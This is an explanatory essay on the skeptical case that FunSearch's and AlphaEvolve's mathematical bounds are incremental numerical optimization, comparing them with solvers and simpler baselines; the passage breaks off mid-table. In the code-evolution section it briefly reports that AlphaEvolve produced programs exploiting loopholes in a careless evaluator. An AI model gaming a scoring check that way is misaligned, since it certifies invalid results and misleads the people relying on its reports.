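# The skeptical case that FunSearch's and AlphaEvolve's mathematical bounds are incremental numerical optimization

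## How the two systems find bounds, and what skeptics dispute

FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) are Google DeepMind systems that search for mathematical objects by rewriting computer programs. A large language model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator scores what the changed program produces. The two systems have improved the best answers known for some open problems, mostly by small amounts. Skeptics regard these gains as incremental numerical optimization. They attribute the gains to heavy computation, a good evaluator and a well-chosen problem, and argue that simpler methods would have produced them too.

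Most of the problems involve finding the largest or smallest possible value of some quantity. A *construction* is an explicit object, such as a set of points or a function, whose value anyone can compute. A *bound* is a proved limit on the unknown best value. A valid construction proves a bound on one side. For example, an arrangement scoring 0.58 proves that the maximum is at least 0.58. Proving a bound on the other side usually requires an argument about every possible object, which these systems mostly do not attempt.

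### The loop on a small problem

Suppose two circles inside a square of side 1 may touch but not overlap, and the sum of their radii should be as large as possible. Circles of radius 0.29 centered at (0.29, 0.29) and (0.71, 0.71) satisfy these conditions, because each just reaches two sides of the square and their centers are about 0.594 apart, more than the 0.58 that the radii add up to. This arrangement proves a lower bound of 0.58 on the largest possible sum.

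The maximum sum of the radii is 2 − √2, or about 0.586, and the proof of this upper bound is short. If the radii sum to *s*, the centers can be at most 1 − *s* apart both horizontally and vertically, so the distance between them is at most √2(1 − *s*). That distance must also be at least *s*, so *s* ≤ 2 − √2. Moving the circles around would never have produced this proof.

To give this problem to either system, a person writes two pieces of code. One is the evaluator, which takes the centers and radii, runs the checks above, and returns either the sum of the radii or a rejection. The other is a starting program, which can be as crude as one that returns two circles of radius 0.25 in opposite corners, for a score of 0.5. The system puts the program into a prompt and asks the model for a better one. One reply might use radii of 0.3 and be rejected because the circles overlap, while another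 might use 0.29 and score 0.58. The system stores the better program in a database and uses it in later prompts. Some rounds later, a reply might replace the typed-in radius with a few lines that grow both circles until they touch, raising the score to 0.5858.

This cycle is called code evolution. The model can be wrong most of the time without spoiling the result, and Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*, describe the evaluator as the guard against the model's false ideas. But a careless evaluator that allowed an overlap of 0.04 would accept the radii of 0.3 and certify an impossible sum of 0.6. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) found programs that exploited such loopholes in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems.

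With 26 circles instead of two, nobody knows the maximum sum of radii. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the system, reports raising the best-known sum from 2.6340 to 2.6358.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Both systems run the same loop, but AlphaEvolve gives the model far more to work with. The comparison below follows Novikov and colleagues.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
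|---|---|---|
| Code the model rewrites | one function, 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Model calls | millions | thousands |
| Language models | small; larger ones brought no benefit | stronger models give better results |
| Prompt | earlier programs only | earlier programs, scores, output, instructions, even papers |
| Scoring one candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |

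Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote one of the first detailed critiques of AlphaEvolve, *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), but in it he calls the drop from FunSearch's millions of model calls to AlphaEvolve's thousands remarkable. AlphaEvolve does not necessarily use less computation overall. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend on the order of 100 compute-hours evaluating a single candidate, so much of the computation has moved from calling the model to running the programs it writes.

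In what Georgiev and colleagues call *search mode*, the evolving program searches for a construction instead of stating one directly. It receives the best construction so far and a fixed time budget, perhaps 100 or 1,000 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds in that time. A single slow call to the model can set off a search through millions of candidates that takes little compute. Programs that make broad jumps tend to do well early in a run, while programs that refine a nearly optimal object tend to do well later.

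In *generalizer mode*, AlphaEvolve evolves one program that must give a good construction for every size of the problem, and the score averages over many sizes. For circle packing, this would mean one program that packs any number of circles well. Such a program has to contain some rule, which a mathematician may be able to read and prove. Search mode instead produces a good object and a collection of heuristics that Georgiev and colleagues admit are hard to interpret.

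### The skeptical case, taken apart

Skeptics tend to make several complaints at once. They are worth separating, because a result can fall to one and survive another.

- The gains are small. A record moves by one unit, or in the fourth decimal place, and mathematics is hardly any further on.
- Computation does the work. If a program tries millions of candidates, the language model may be little more than an expensive way to start a numerical search.
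- Simpler methods do as well. The way to find out is a baseline, meaning a simpler method run on the same task. Georgiev and colleagues themselves think that experts using traditional methods could likely have matched some of their improvements.
- People supplied the decisive ideas. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months on finding the constraints and scoring rules that steered it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues put their own average set-up time at no more than a few hours.
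- The results explain little. A table of coordinates can prove a bound and leave the reason for it obscure. Fawzi and Romera Paredes maintain the opposite for FunSearch, on the ground that its programs show how a solution comes about.

The size of the gains is the easiest of these to check. Each of the two best-publicized AlphaEvolve records improved on the previous bound by exactly one.

### One more sphere

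The kissing number in a given dimension is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. It is 6 in two dimensions and 12 in three. Mathematicians know the exact value only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In dimension 11, the best construction had 582 spheres for about forty years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov reached 592 in a 2022 preprint. Cohn and Li (2024) list 592 as the lower bound and 868 as the upper bound. AlphaEvolve found a construction with 593 soon afterward.

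Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres in advance and placed their centers at distance 2 from the origin. For every pair of centers closer than 2, the evaluator added a penalty equal to the shortfall. A total penalty of zero means the arrangement is valid. Floating-point arithmetic rarely gives exactly zero, so they accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰ and used a mathematical result to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. The bound of 593 is therefore proved, although the search that produced it was entirely numerical.

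Davis calculates that the extra sphere closes 0.36 percent of the gap between 592 and 868. Ganzhinov's bound of 592 takes up one paragraph of a 26-page study of geometric symmetry that also improved the bounds in dimensions 10 and 14. Davis, who disclaims expertise in the field, thinks that kind of mathematics seems more interesting and more fruitful. This comparison is fair, but Davis also makes an unfair one with a paper by de Laat and Leijenhorst, crediting it with another route to 592 when it actually improved upper bounds.

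AlphaEvolve's record of 593 lasted about a year. In March 2026, researchers at Together AI and Stanford opened EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents belonging to different people post solutions, compare scores and discuss methods. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents there raised the bound to 594, and that further work with agents raised it to 604. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) also gives 604 as the current figure. AlphaEvolve's bound was therefore well below what a construction could reach, which counts against treating it as a landmark, though the methods that overtook it also relied on language models.

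### One multiplication fewer

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of blocks and applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48.

Methods using fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge, but none could be applied recursively to larger matrices over ordinary numbers. The count matters because of recursion. A recursive method cuts each *n*×*n* matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, multiplies the blocks using 48 block products, and computes each of those products the same way. The total work then grows as *n* to the power log₄ 48, or about 2.7925, compared with about 2.8074 for Strassen's method.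 For matrices with 4,096 rows, which allow six rounds of recursion, this saves roughly 12 percent of the multiplications.

The discovery fits the phrase "numerical optimization" quite literally, because AlphaEvolve evolved an optimizer that then found the method with 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues started from a standard gradient-based optimizer and scored each rewritten version by the fewest multiplications it reached and by how many random starts reached that number. Over 15 rounds of changes, the model added random noise, a penalty that pulled entries toward whole and half numbers, and new schedules for several settings. The evaluator rounded the results so that the final method would be exact.

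Davis points out that the method uses complex numbers even when the matrices are real, and that one complex multiplication requires three real ones. The true count for real matrices would therefore be between 50 and 144, which is worse than Strassen's 49. Davis also notes that an exponent of 2.792 is far above the roughly 2.37 of the best theoretical methods, but grants that those methods are completely impractical.

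The first doubt was out of date within weeks. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives a version with only rational coefficients, so 48 real multiplications now suffice for real 4×4 matrices. The University of Lille's catalogue of such algorithms lists this version as a variant of AlphaEvolve's. The paper also writes out a change of coordinates that removes the complex numbers from another AlphaEvolve method, which multiplies a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix in 63 multiplications. The change uses diagonal matrices whose diagonal entries are 1 and the imaginary unit. The complex numbers in that method came from the coordinates AlphaEvolve happened to use.

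A different practical doubt remains, because additions also take time. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, cut the additions and scalings in the 48-product method from 315 to 204. This brings the leading term of its operation count to 7.375 times *n* to the power 2.7925. The best comparable version of Strassen's method has a larger exponent but a smaller constant, about 5.73. Going by these leading terms, the new method needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about 24 million rows. If both methods first convert the matrices to another basis, the constants are about 5.67 for the new method and 5 for Strassen's, and the crossover falls to around 4,500 rows, not counting the operations needed for conversion. People do use matrices of that size, but running time also depends on how data moves through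 memory, which operation counts don't measure.

The doubt about theory remains because 48 multiplications is still the record for 4×4 matrices, so the exponent that a 4×4 method gives has not fallen since. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists a method with 47 multiplications as an open problem, rates it "moderately interesting", and warns that someone might solve it with more computing power and no mathematical insight.

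### Size and insight

The skeptics are right that both records are small numerical improvements, but it is less clear how much they matter. Strassen's discovery saved one multiplication, from 8 to 7, and it overturned the assumption that the work must grow as the cube of *n*. The figure of 0.36 percent is also an unreliable measure, because it depends on an upper bound of 868 that may be far above the true kissing number. If the true number were 604, AlphaEvolve's additional sphere would have closed a twelfth of the remaining gap. Davis concedes that mathematicians have sometimes been excited by much smaller percentage gains.

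The same is true of other kissing records. In dimension 25, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, raised the bound from 197,579 to 197,580. Their AI research system found that a whole layer of 552 points could move together, with the distances between them unchanged, and that this made room for one more point. The percentage gain is tiny, but it rests on a geometric idea that a reader can follow. In dimension 12, *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) raised the bound from 840 to 841. Its search also found 842 points whose largest inner product was 0.5009, but a valid arrangement allows at most 0.5, so this doesn't count as a record.

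The improvement from 593 to 604 spheres shows that the number of spheres added can be a poor measure of difficulty. According to Bianchi and colleagues, reaching 594 took a new formulation of the optimization problem and the observation that most of the inner products between the vectors were close to simple whole numbers. Rounding them to those numbers turned a numerical solution that nearly worked into an exact construction. The same method then produced 595 through 600 with relatively little effort, but stalled there. An agent compared all the constructions so far, found 496 vectors common to all of them, and widened the search to a larger algebraic space around that shared core, which added the last four spheres.

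## FunSearch's cap sets and bin-packing rules

FunSearch's best-known result concerns *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of vectors with *n* entries, each entry 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to zero. Addition is entry by entry modulo 3, so 2 + 2 = 1. Geometrically, no three vectors in the set lie on a line. For *n* = 2 there are nine vectors, and the largest cap set has four of them, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to *n* = 6, where it is 112.

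In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) wrote the algorithm that builds cap sets themselves and used FunSearch to evolve only one function in it, which gives each vector a priority. Their algorithm, which they call a skeleton, computes all the priorities at the start, then goes through the vectors from highest priority to lowest and adds each one unless it would complete a forbidden triple. It is greedy, meaning that it never takes back a choice, and the priorities don't change as the set grows.

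The starting function gives every vector a priority of 0. The skeleton then considers the vectors in dictionary order and keeps only those that contain no 2, because any vector with a 2 completes a triple with two earlier ones. In dimension 8, that makes 2⁸ = 256 vectors. The largest cap set previously known in that dimension had 496 vectors and was built by combining smaller cap sets in a complicated way. FunSearch evolved a priority function that produces a cap set of 512.

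Sixteen extra vectors is a gain of about 3 percent, and only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, rebuilt FunSearch for mathematicians with small budgets and tried the same problem with seven models, eight runs each. The best result was 448, the same size one gets by combining the best cap sets in dimensions 6 and 2 (112 × 4), though some of the models may have seen the program for 512 in their training data. Longer runs did not help. One model reached 379 in the best of its eight short runs, but only 370 in a single run with 50 times the budget of a short one. Computation matters here, as the skeptics say, but it seems to help mostly by allowing many independent attempts.

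### A symmetry in the code

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension *n*. Its size is roughly *C* to the power *n* for some unknown constant *C*. The vectors without a 2 form a cap set of size 2 to the power *n*, so *C* is at least 2, and Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2017 that it is at most 2.756. The new cap set in dimension 8 does not improve the lower bound, because 512 to the power 1/8 is only about 2.181 and the bound was already 2.2180.

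Better lower bounds come from *admissible sets*, which are collections of vectors that specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones in higher dimensions. Using a similar greedy skeleton, FunSearch built an admissible set of vectors with 12 entries each, 7 of them nonzero. The set has the maximum possible size of 792 vectors, one for each way of choosing the 7 nonzero positions. This raised the lower bound on *C* to 2.2184.

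The evolved priority function loops over the 12 entries and uses each entry's position only through its remainder when divided by 4. It therefore treats the entries as four groups of three, and rotating the entries within a group leaves the priority unchanged. Romera-Paredes and colleagues checked the admissible set and found that it had the same symmetry, which was not guaranteed because the skeleton skips some high-priority vectors. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a review of FunSearch, Davis (2024) credits the observation to Ellenberg, a co-author of the FunSearch paper.

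The team then rewrote the skeleton to search only for symmetric sets. Up to rotation, a group of three entries has 7 usable patterns instead of 27. This cuts the number of candidate 24-entry vectors from about 282 billion to under 6 million, before counting nonzero entries. FunSearch found a symmetric set of 237,984 such vectors, which gives a lower bound of 2.2202.

The total improvement in *C*, from 2.2180 to 2.2202, closes about 0.4 percent of the gap to the upper bound. It looks less trivial given that *C* is raised to the power of the dimension, so in 700 dimensions it doubles the size of the cap set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call it the largest improvement in 20 years but acknowledge that the new lower bound is still far from the upper bound.

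Most of the gain came after a person had read the code. Davis finds this exchange the most interesting part of the project and gives Ellenberg 99.99 percent of the credit for it. That seems to understate FunSearch's contribution a little, since its output gave Ellenberg something unusual to notice. Fewer than 1 percent of the full-size sets with 12 entries have the symmetry, yet all three runs that found a full-size set found a symmetric one.

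### What the model knew

Davis's main argument is that the model's success indicates nothing about its knowledge of mathematics or its ability to reason, because the prompts did not explain what the code was for. Each prompt contained two earlier priority functions, with the better one second, and the header of a third for the model to complete. The prompt did not explain the greedy algorithm or define the constraint. Davis argues that even a superhuman mathematician who could state and prove the true value of *C* would have had no chance to use that ability in the model's place.

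Davis overstates one detail. The skeleton begins with the words "Finds large cap sets", and the description inside the priority function also mentions the cap set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed only the other functions when they built a prompt, so these words probably reached the model. But they don't claim that the model used them. They believe the model uses little context about the problem, and describe it as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". They and Davis therefore mostly agree on the substance.

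This form of the argument does not apply to AlphaEvolve. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's users, recommends supplying a precise mathematical formulation of the problem, which then goes into every prompt. When Novikov and colleagues removed the context from the prompts, AlphaEvolve found worse solutions to the matrix multiplication and kissing number problems. A weaker version of Davis's point still applies, because a high score doesn't show how the model used the description. The model may have understood something about the geometry of spheres, or it may only have recognized a type of problem that programmers usually solve with a certain optimizer.

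### Replacing the model

If the model contributes so little mathematics, a cruder method might do its job. The FunSearch team tested this in an experiment described in the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They kept the skeleton, the evaluator and the evolutionary database, but replaced the model with random changes to the code. Each change inserted a new variable, computed from existing variables or constants with an operation from a fixed list, such as addition, a logarithm or a maximum. It could also delete or swap existing operations. The task was to build a symmetric admissible set of vectors with 15 entries each, where a full-size set contains 3,003 vectors.

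Davis obtained figures for FunSearch's best run from the team. That run started 1,161 vectors short of the full size. It was 468 short after 840 calls to the model and 75 short after 88,548 calls, and it had the complete set after 1,732,100 calls. The version without a model generated more than a million programs before it came within 800 vectors. None of its runs got closer than 240, even after more than 50 million programs.

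This is good evidence against the claim that any search would have done as well, because the two versions differed only in where new programs came from. To give the random changes a fair chance, the team tuned them so that they could in principle reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, and kept having to add missing operations by hand. But this was only one hand-made alternative, and a cleverer one might do better. The random version did better than the team expected, which they attributed to the strength of the skeleton and the evolutionary process. FunSearch needed both of these too, since it never found the full set when the team removed the skeleton or when they kept sending the model the same initial prompt.

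None of this requires the model to understand admissible sets. A model trained on human code tends to write loops over the entries of a vector, comparisons between neighboring entries, and steps that repeat at regular intervals. Good admissible sets can have similar regularities, so these ordinary programming habits help the search in a way that random edits, such as inserting a logarithm at an arbitrary place, rarely do.

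Romera-Paredes and colleagues give a similar explanation, and add that FunSearch favors short programs and therefore finds objects with short descriptions. They connect this to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Davis finds a bias toward short code plausible but calls Kolmogorov complexity a red herring. By that measure, a brute-force search of about 40 lines would be an excellent program, since it would in principle give the exact maximum in any dimension, but it would take too long to finish.

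A SAT solver is a stronger baseline than random changes. This general-purpose software searches for yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Here, each value records whether a particular vector belongs to the set. Fred Tyrrell had used one to obtain the earlier bound of 2.2180. In the FunSearch team's tests on five problem sizes, the solver alone found a full-size set only for vectors with 9 entries, while FunSearch succeeded up to 12. The solver reached 11 with extra constraints that Tyrrell had worked out by hand, and FunSearch reached 15 with the symmetry.

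The team gave the solver plenty of computing time, splitting each problem into 1,024 parts and running each part for at least 50 hours. According to the supplement, a FunSearch experiment of two million programs takes two days on 15 graphics processors and five ordinary servers, at an estimated cost of $800 to $1,400. But the comparison leaves out an obvious test, running the solver with FunSearch's symmetry. The symmetry makes the problem smaller for any method, so a solver that used it might have gone well beyond 11 entries. The results show that FunSearch was good at finding a helpful restriction, but not whether it was still the best tool once people knew the restriction.

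### Packing bins

FunSearch's other prominent result is less convincing. In *online bin packing*, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before anyone knows the size of the next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two simple, standard rules are *first fit*, which puts the item into the first bin with enough room, and *best fit*, which puts it into the fullest bin with enough room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores every bin for the arriving item.

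FunSearch's bin-packing rules did far better than the standard rules on the data they were meant for. One test packed 100,000 items into bins of capacity 100, with item sizes following a Weibull distribution, in this case a bell-shaped curve centered near 40. Best fit, a standard rule, used 3.79 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the evolved rule used only 0.03 percent more. Another test used bins of capacity 150 and items spread evenly between 20 and 100. On its largest instances, the excess fell from 4.94 percent with best fit to 2.47 percent with the evolved rule.

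In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested the rules on a much wider range of data. They compared five evolved rules, three of them from FunSearch, with five hand-made ones on 6,064 instances. Best fit came first and used on average 5.85 percent more bins than the theoretical minimum. FunSearch's best rule for evenly spread sizes came second. Its rule for Weibull sizes came last on every dataset and used on average 113.21 percent more bins than the minimum. Adjusting the constants in the evolved rules made little difference.

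Even second place may be less impressive than it sounds. The rule for evenly spread sizes distinguishes only between gaps of up to 21 units. Many of the test bins have capacities in the thousands, and with those bins the rule will behave almost exactly like first fit.

Poor generalization is not a fatal objection, since anyone who tunes a rule to one distribution should expect it to do worse on others. It matters more whether tuning a rule this well takes a language model and a million or so programs. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, which they revised in 2026, argue that it does not. They studied the two FunSearch rules, which they call c12 (for evenly spread sizes) and c14 (for Weibull sizes), and reduced both to one idea with two thresholds, *a* and *b*:

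1. If the item would leave a gap of at most *a* in some bin, put it into the bin where it fits most tightly.
2. Otherwise, put it into a bin where it would leave a gap of at least *b*, choosing among these bins by a standard rule such as first fit.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

For evenly spread sizes, the best thresholds were 5 and 24. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when one bin has 55 units free and another has 75. Best fit puts it in the bin with 55, leaving a gap of 15 that can never be filled because no item is smaller than 20. The two-threshold rule rules out a gap of 15 and puts the item in the other bin, where the remaining 35 units can still hold another item. The first bin stays open for an item of, say, 52, which would nearly fill it.

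The rule works because small items are absent or rare and many items arrive. With few items, the bins it holds open may never receive an item that fits well, and c12 itself does worse than best fit when there are fewer than about 90 items.

On average, the two-threshold rule used 0.71 percent fewer bins than c12 and 0.12 percent fewer than c14. These margins are small, and Herrmann and Pallez themselves describe the performance as comparable. The difference in effort is much larger, since all their experiments, including the tuning, take a few minutes on a laptop. The thresholds need setting again for each distribution, but this hardly matters when tuning is so quick.

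Herrmann and Pallez also question whether FunSearch had a bin-packing record to beat. They found no earlier work on online bin packing with item sizes distributed uniformly above a nonzero minimum, or with Weibull-distributed sizes. FunSearch outperformed general-purpose rules that ignore the distribution, on instances for which nobody seems to have published a specialized rule. Herrmann and Pallez suspect that researchers had not considered the question important. Specialists had, however, been publishing bounds on cap sets for decades.

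Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing that a better rule than best fit existed may have helped them find one. This weakens their case more than they suggest, because they also found the two thresholds by analyzing FunSearch's rules. They have shown that a simple rule is enough, but they can't show from this work whether anyone would have looked for it without FunSearch.

### Is the evolved code interpretable?

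Romera-Paredes and colleagues call FunSearch's programs interpretable in the sense that they are easier to understand than a list of numbers. Herrmann and Pallez set a higher standard. They call a method interpretable if a person can correctly and efficiently predict its results, and they want the reader to learn something usable from it.

c12 comes fairly close to meeting that standard. It is a list of conditions on the size of the gap, and several of them turn out to have no effect. The FunSearch team had already understood the main point in 2023: the supplement explains that best fit can leave gaps of 18 or 19, which no item will ever fill. They did not take the further step of writing down a simpler rule.

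c14 is a few lines of arithmetic, and it fails. Its last step subtracts from each bin's score the score of the neighboring bin in the list, for no evident reason. To find out what it does, Herrmann and Pallez had to run it on thousands of items and compare its choices with those of *worst fit*, a rule that picks the emptiest bin. They found that c14 usually opens a new bin when worst fit would leave a gap of less than about 20, a number that appears nowhere in the code. They would have studied a black box in the same way.

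The cap set programs are just as uneven. The team read the code for the 512 vectors alongside the vectors themselves and found an explicit description of them as four blocks of 128, similar to a known construction of the 112 vectors in dimension 6. The symmetry that Ellenberg noticed led directly to better bounds, which is strong evidence that somebody learned something from a program. But the team had to run FunSearch again with a modified score to get a version of that code whose pattern was easier to see. The function behind the final bound of 2.2202 mixes square roots with powers of 0.95 and 0.02, and the supplement includes it with no explanation of why it works.

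Ellenberg and colleagues report learning something more modest from FunSearch's output. They asked it for large sets of points on a square grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. The evolved functions almost always favored points near the edge. Points that are far apart are less likely to form such triangles, but the researchers had not thought of favoring the edge until they saw the results. A function evolved on a 9×9 grid also beat random priorities on much larger grids, and did slightly better than a hand-written rule that favors points far from the center. But the researchers noticed the pattern in the point sets, and every other machine-learning method they tried on the problem produced it too, so this insight did not depend on readable code.

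## AlphaEvolve's records against standard solvers and simple sampling

FunSearch's developers compared it with a SAT solver. Google DeepMind has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so other researchers have tested its results by trying the same problems with other methods. Some used software without a language model, while others kept a language model but removed most of the evolutionary search.

### Packing without a language model

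A *global solver* is general-purpose software that takes an objective and a list of equations and inequalities and searches for the best solution that satisfies them. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, gave three families of AlphaEvolve's problems to two unmodified solvers, the commercial Xpress and the open-source SCIP. For packing *n* circles into a unit square, each circle *i* has a center (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a radius rᵢ. The solver maximizes the sum of the radii under two kinds of condition:

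- xᵢ and yᵢ both lie between rᵢ and 1 − rᵢ, so every circle stays inside the square.
- (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for every pair of circles, so no two overlap.

With 32 circles, the problem has 96 unknowns and 496 pair conditions. The solver divides the range of possible values into regions. For each region, it solves an easier problem whose answer is at least as good as any packing in that region, and it discards the region if that answer is no better than the best packing found so far. If every region is discarded, the best packing found is optimal. Meanwhile, other routines in the solver look for good packings.

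| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | Global solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square, sum of radii | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63591 |
| 32 circles in a square, sum of radii | higher | 2.93794 | 2.93957 |
| 16 points in the plane, squared ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88927 | 12.88924 |
| 14 points in space, same ratio | lower | 4.16585 | 4.16578 |
| 11 unit hexagons in a hexagon, side of the outer one | lower | 3.93010 | 3.92485 |
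| 12 unit hexagons in a hexagon, same side | lower | 3.94192 | 3.94165 |

The solver's figure for 26 circles comes from FICO, which sells Xpress and published its first results in June 2025, a month after AlphaEvolve's debut. The other figures come from Berthold and colleagues. DeepMind's own checking code accepted all these solutions.

Hexagons are harder to describe to a solver than circles because they can rotate. Two hexagons avoid overlapping if and only if some line separates them, so the model certifies that line with twelve extra unknowns per pair, one for each side. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues say in their May 2026 sequel, *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, that anyone with a graduate education in optimization should be able to follow this formulation. They also show how much the choice of formulation matters. Adding a logically redundant condition, a minimum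 distance between the centers, raised the number of polygon problems for which any solution was found from 416 to 734 out of 750. This approach uses no language model but still depends on a person to formulate the problem well.

Global solvers mostly didn't prove optimality on these problems, although FICO advertises that they do so whereas AlphaEvolve only finds good solutions. For 32 circles, the sequel's upper bound of 3.1915 comes from a short argument about area and is about 8.6 percent above the best packing. For packing polygons, the solvers proved optimality only in some cases with five pieces or fewer. The typical run in the sequel also began with up to 5,000 seconds of local optimization from random starting points. AlphaEvolve's programs carry out much the same kind of search, which supports describing these records as numerical optimization.

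Two of the five authors, Timo Berthold and Imre Pólik, have a commercial interest. Their INFORMS article *What GenAI Taught Us About the Future of Global Optimization* (2026) identifies them as directors at FICO who lead the teams developing its solvers. Since anyone can check a packing, this interest could hardly have affected the numbers, but it may have affected which problems they reported on. All three families are geometric and involve fairly few objects. Berthold and colleagues did not try AlphaEvolve's kissing arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, which would need 6,523 coordinates and 175,528 pair conditions.

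They also knew the records in advance, and they acknowledge that AI systems drew attention to classical problems that optimization researchers had not revisited for some time. But the solvers also beat records that AlphaEvolve had not touched, which makes this weakness smaller than it may seem. In the sequel, they beat a record that had stood since 1998 by packing 11 cubes into a smaller cube.

Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, responded to the solvers' results with a hybrid method. Their language model writes three functions instead of a whole search program. The functions create a starting arrangement, improve an arrangement, and shake it by a chosen amount. A fixed loop then alternates shaking and improving and rejects any worse result, a standard technique called basin-hopping. A program evolved for 11 hexagons reached a side length of 3.9245, ahead of the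 solvers' first result, and the same program reached 4.5275 for 16 hexagons.

By May the solvers had reached 3.92451 for 11 hexagons. The two approaches now agree to within about 0.0001 for 11, 12, 14, 15, 17 and 23 hexagons, although a person first had to adjust the evolved code for three of those sizes. The evolved program is still ahead by about 0.0004 for 16 hexagons. Such close agreement between very different methods suggests that little is left to gain on most of these packings, and that the choice of method matters less than the early comparisons implied.

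### Open versions of AlphaEvolve

Asankhaya Sharma released OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, in the same month that DeepMind announced the original. His announcement, Hugging Face's *OpenEvolve* (2025), describes one attempt to pack 26 circles. The starting program arranged the circles in rings, and their radii summed to about 1.87. Later programs used a hexagonal pattern (2.18) and then a staggered grid (2.32). The final program replaced the patterns with SLSQP, an optimizer in the widely used SciPy library, and reached 2.634.

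SLSQP is a local optimizer. It starts from one arrangement and makes small changes that increase the objective within the constraints, until no small change helps. To use it, the evolved program had to state the objective and the constraints, as Berthold and colleagues did by hand for their solvers. The language model therefore did part of the modeler's job, helped by a prompt that Sharma had changed partway through to suggest optimization techniques. The announcement presents 2.634 as matching AlphaEvolve's result to within 0.04 percent, but to three decimals that is the earlier record that AlphaEvolve had beaten.

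In his slides on *OpenEvolve*, Sharma warns users that the method "Requires human ingenuity in formulating the problem". Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) later supplied that ingenuity in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, using OpenEvolve to fill grids with zeros and ones. They aimed to place as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine intersections.

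Mathematicians had already proved an upper bound of 116 ones for a grid of 11 rows and 21 columns. OpenEvolve found a grid with 116, which settled the exact value, and it settled two other open cases in the same way. A search for constructions can therefore settle a problem when someone else has proved the matching bound.

Bhan and colleagues also give lower bounds for 41 other grids, where they know of no earlier published bounds. These are weaker evidence. OpenEvolve found the right number for only four of seven grids with known answers, so some of the 41 bounds can probably be improved. Each grid cost about $15 to $30.

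Sakana AI designed its ShinkaEvolve system to need fewer attempts. The paper *ShinkaEvolve* reports a new record for 26 circles after only 150 programs and credits three changes: a better way to choose which programs to build on, a filter that rejects code too similar to earlier code, and a rule that learns which language model to call. The run cost about $12, so small records of this kind probably no longer require DeepMind's resources.

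### Sampling without evolution

None of these systems shows that evolution itself was necessary. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this with two much simpler methods:

- *Independent sampling* sends the same prompt to the model again and again, about 2,000 times, and keeps the best program.
- *Sequential sampling* asks for 20 programs, then for 20 more with three earlier programs and their scores in each prompt. It picks those three at random from the programs in the previous round that ran without errors, however well they scored. After ten rounds it starts again from nothing.

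They compared both with ShinkaEvolve on nine problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models, the same sparse prompts and a budget of $20 per problem. Sebastian Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and Yonatan Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there, so the comparison did not come from a rival.

The table below gives their results, ordered by how many numbers a program has to choose. An arrow shows whether higher or lower is better.

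| Problem | Numbers to choose | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 3 | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 22 | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Distance ratio, 16 points ↓ | 32 | 12.890 | 12.88927 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
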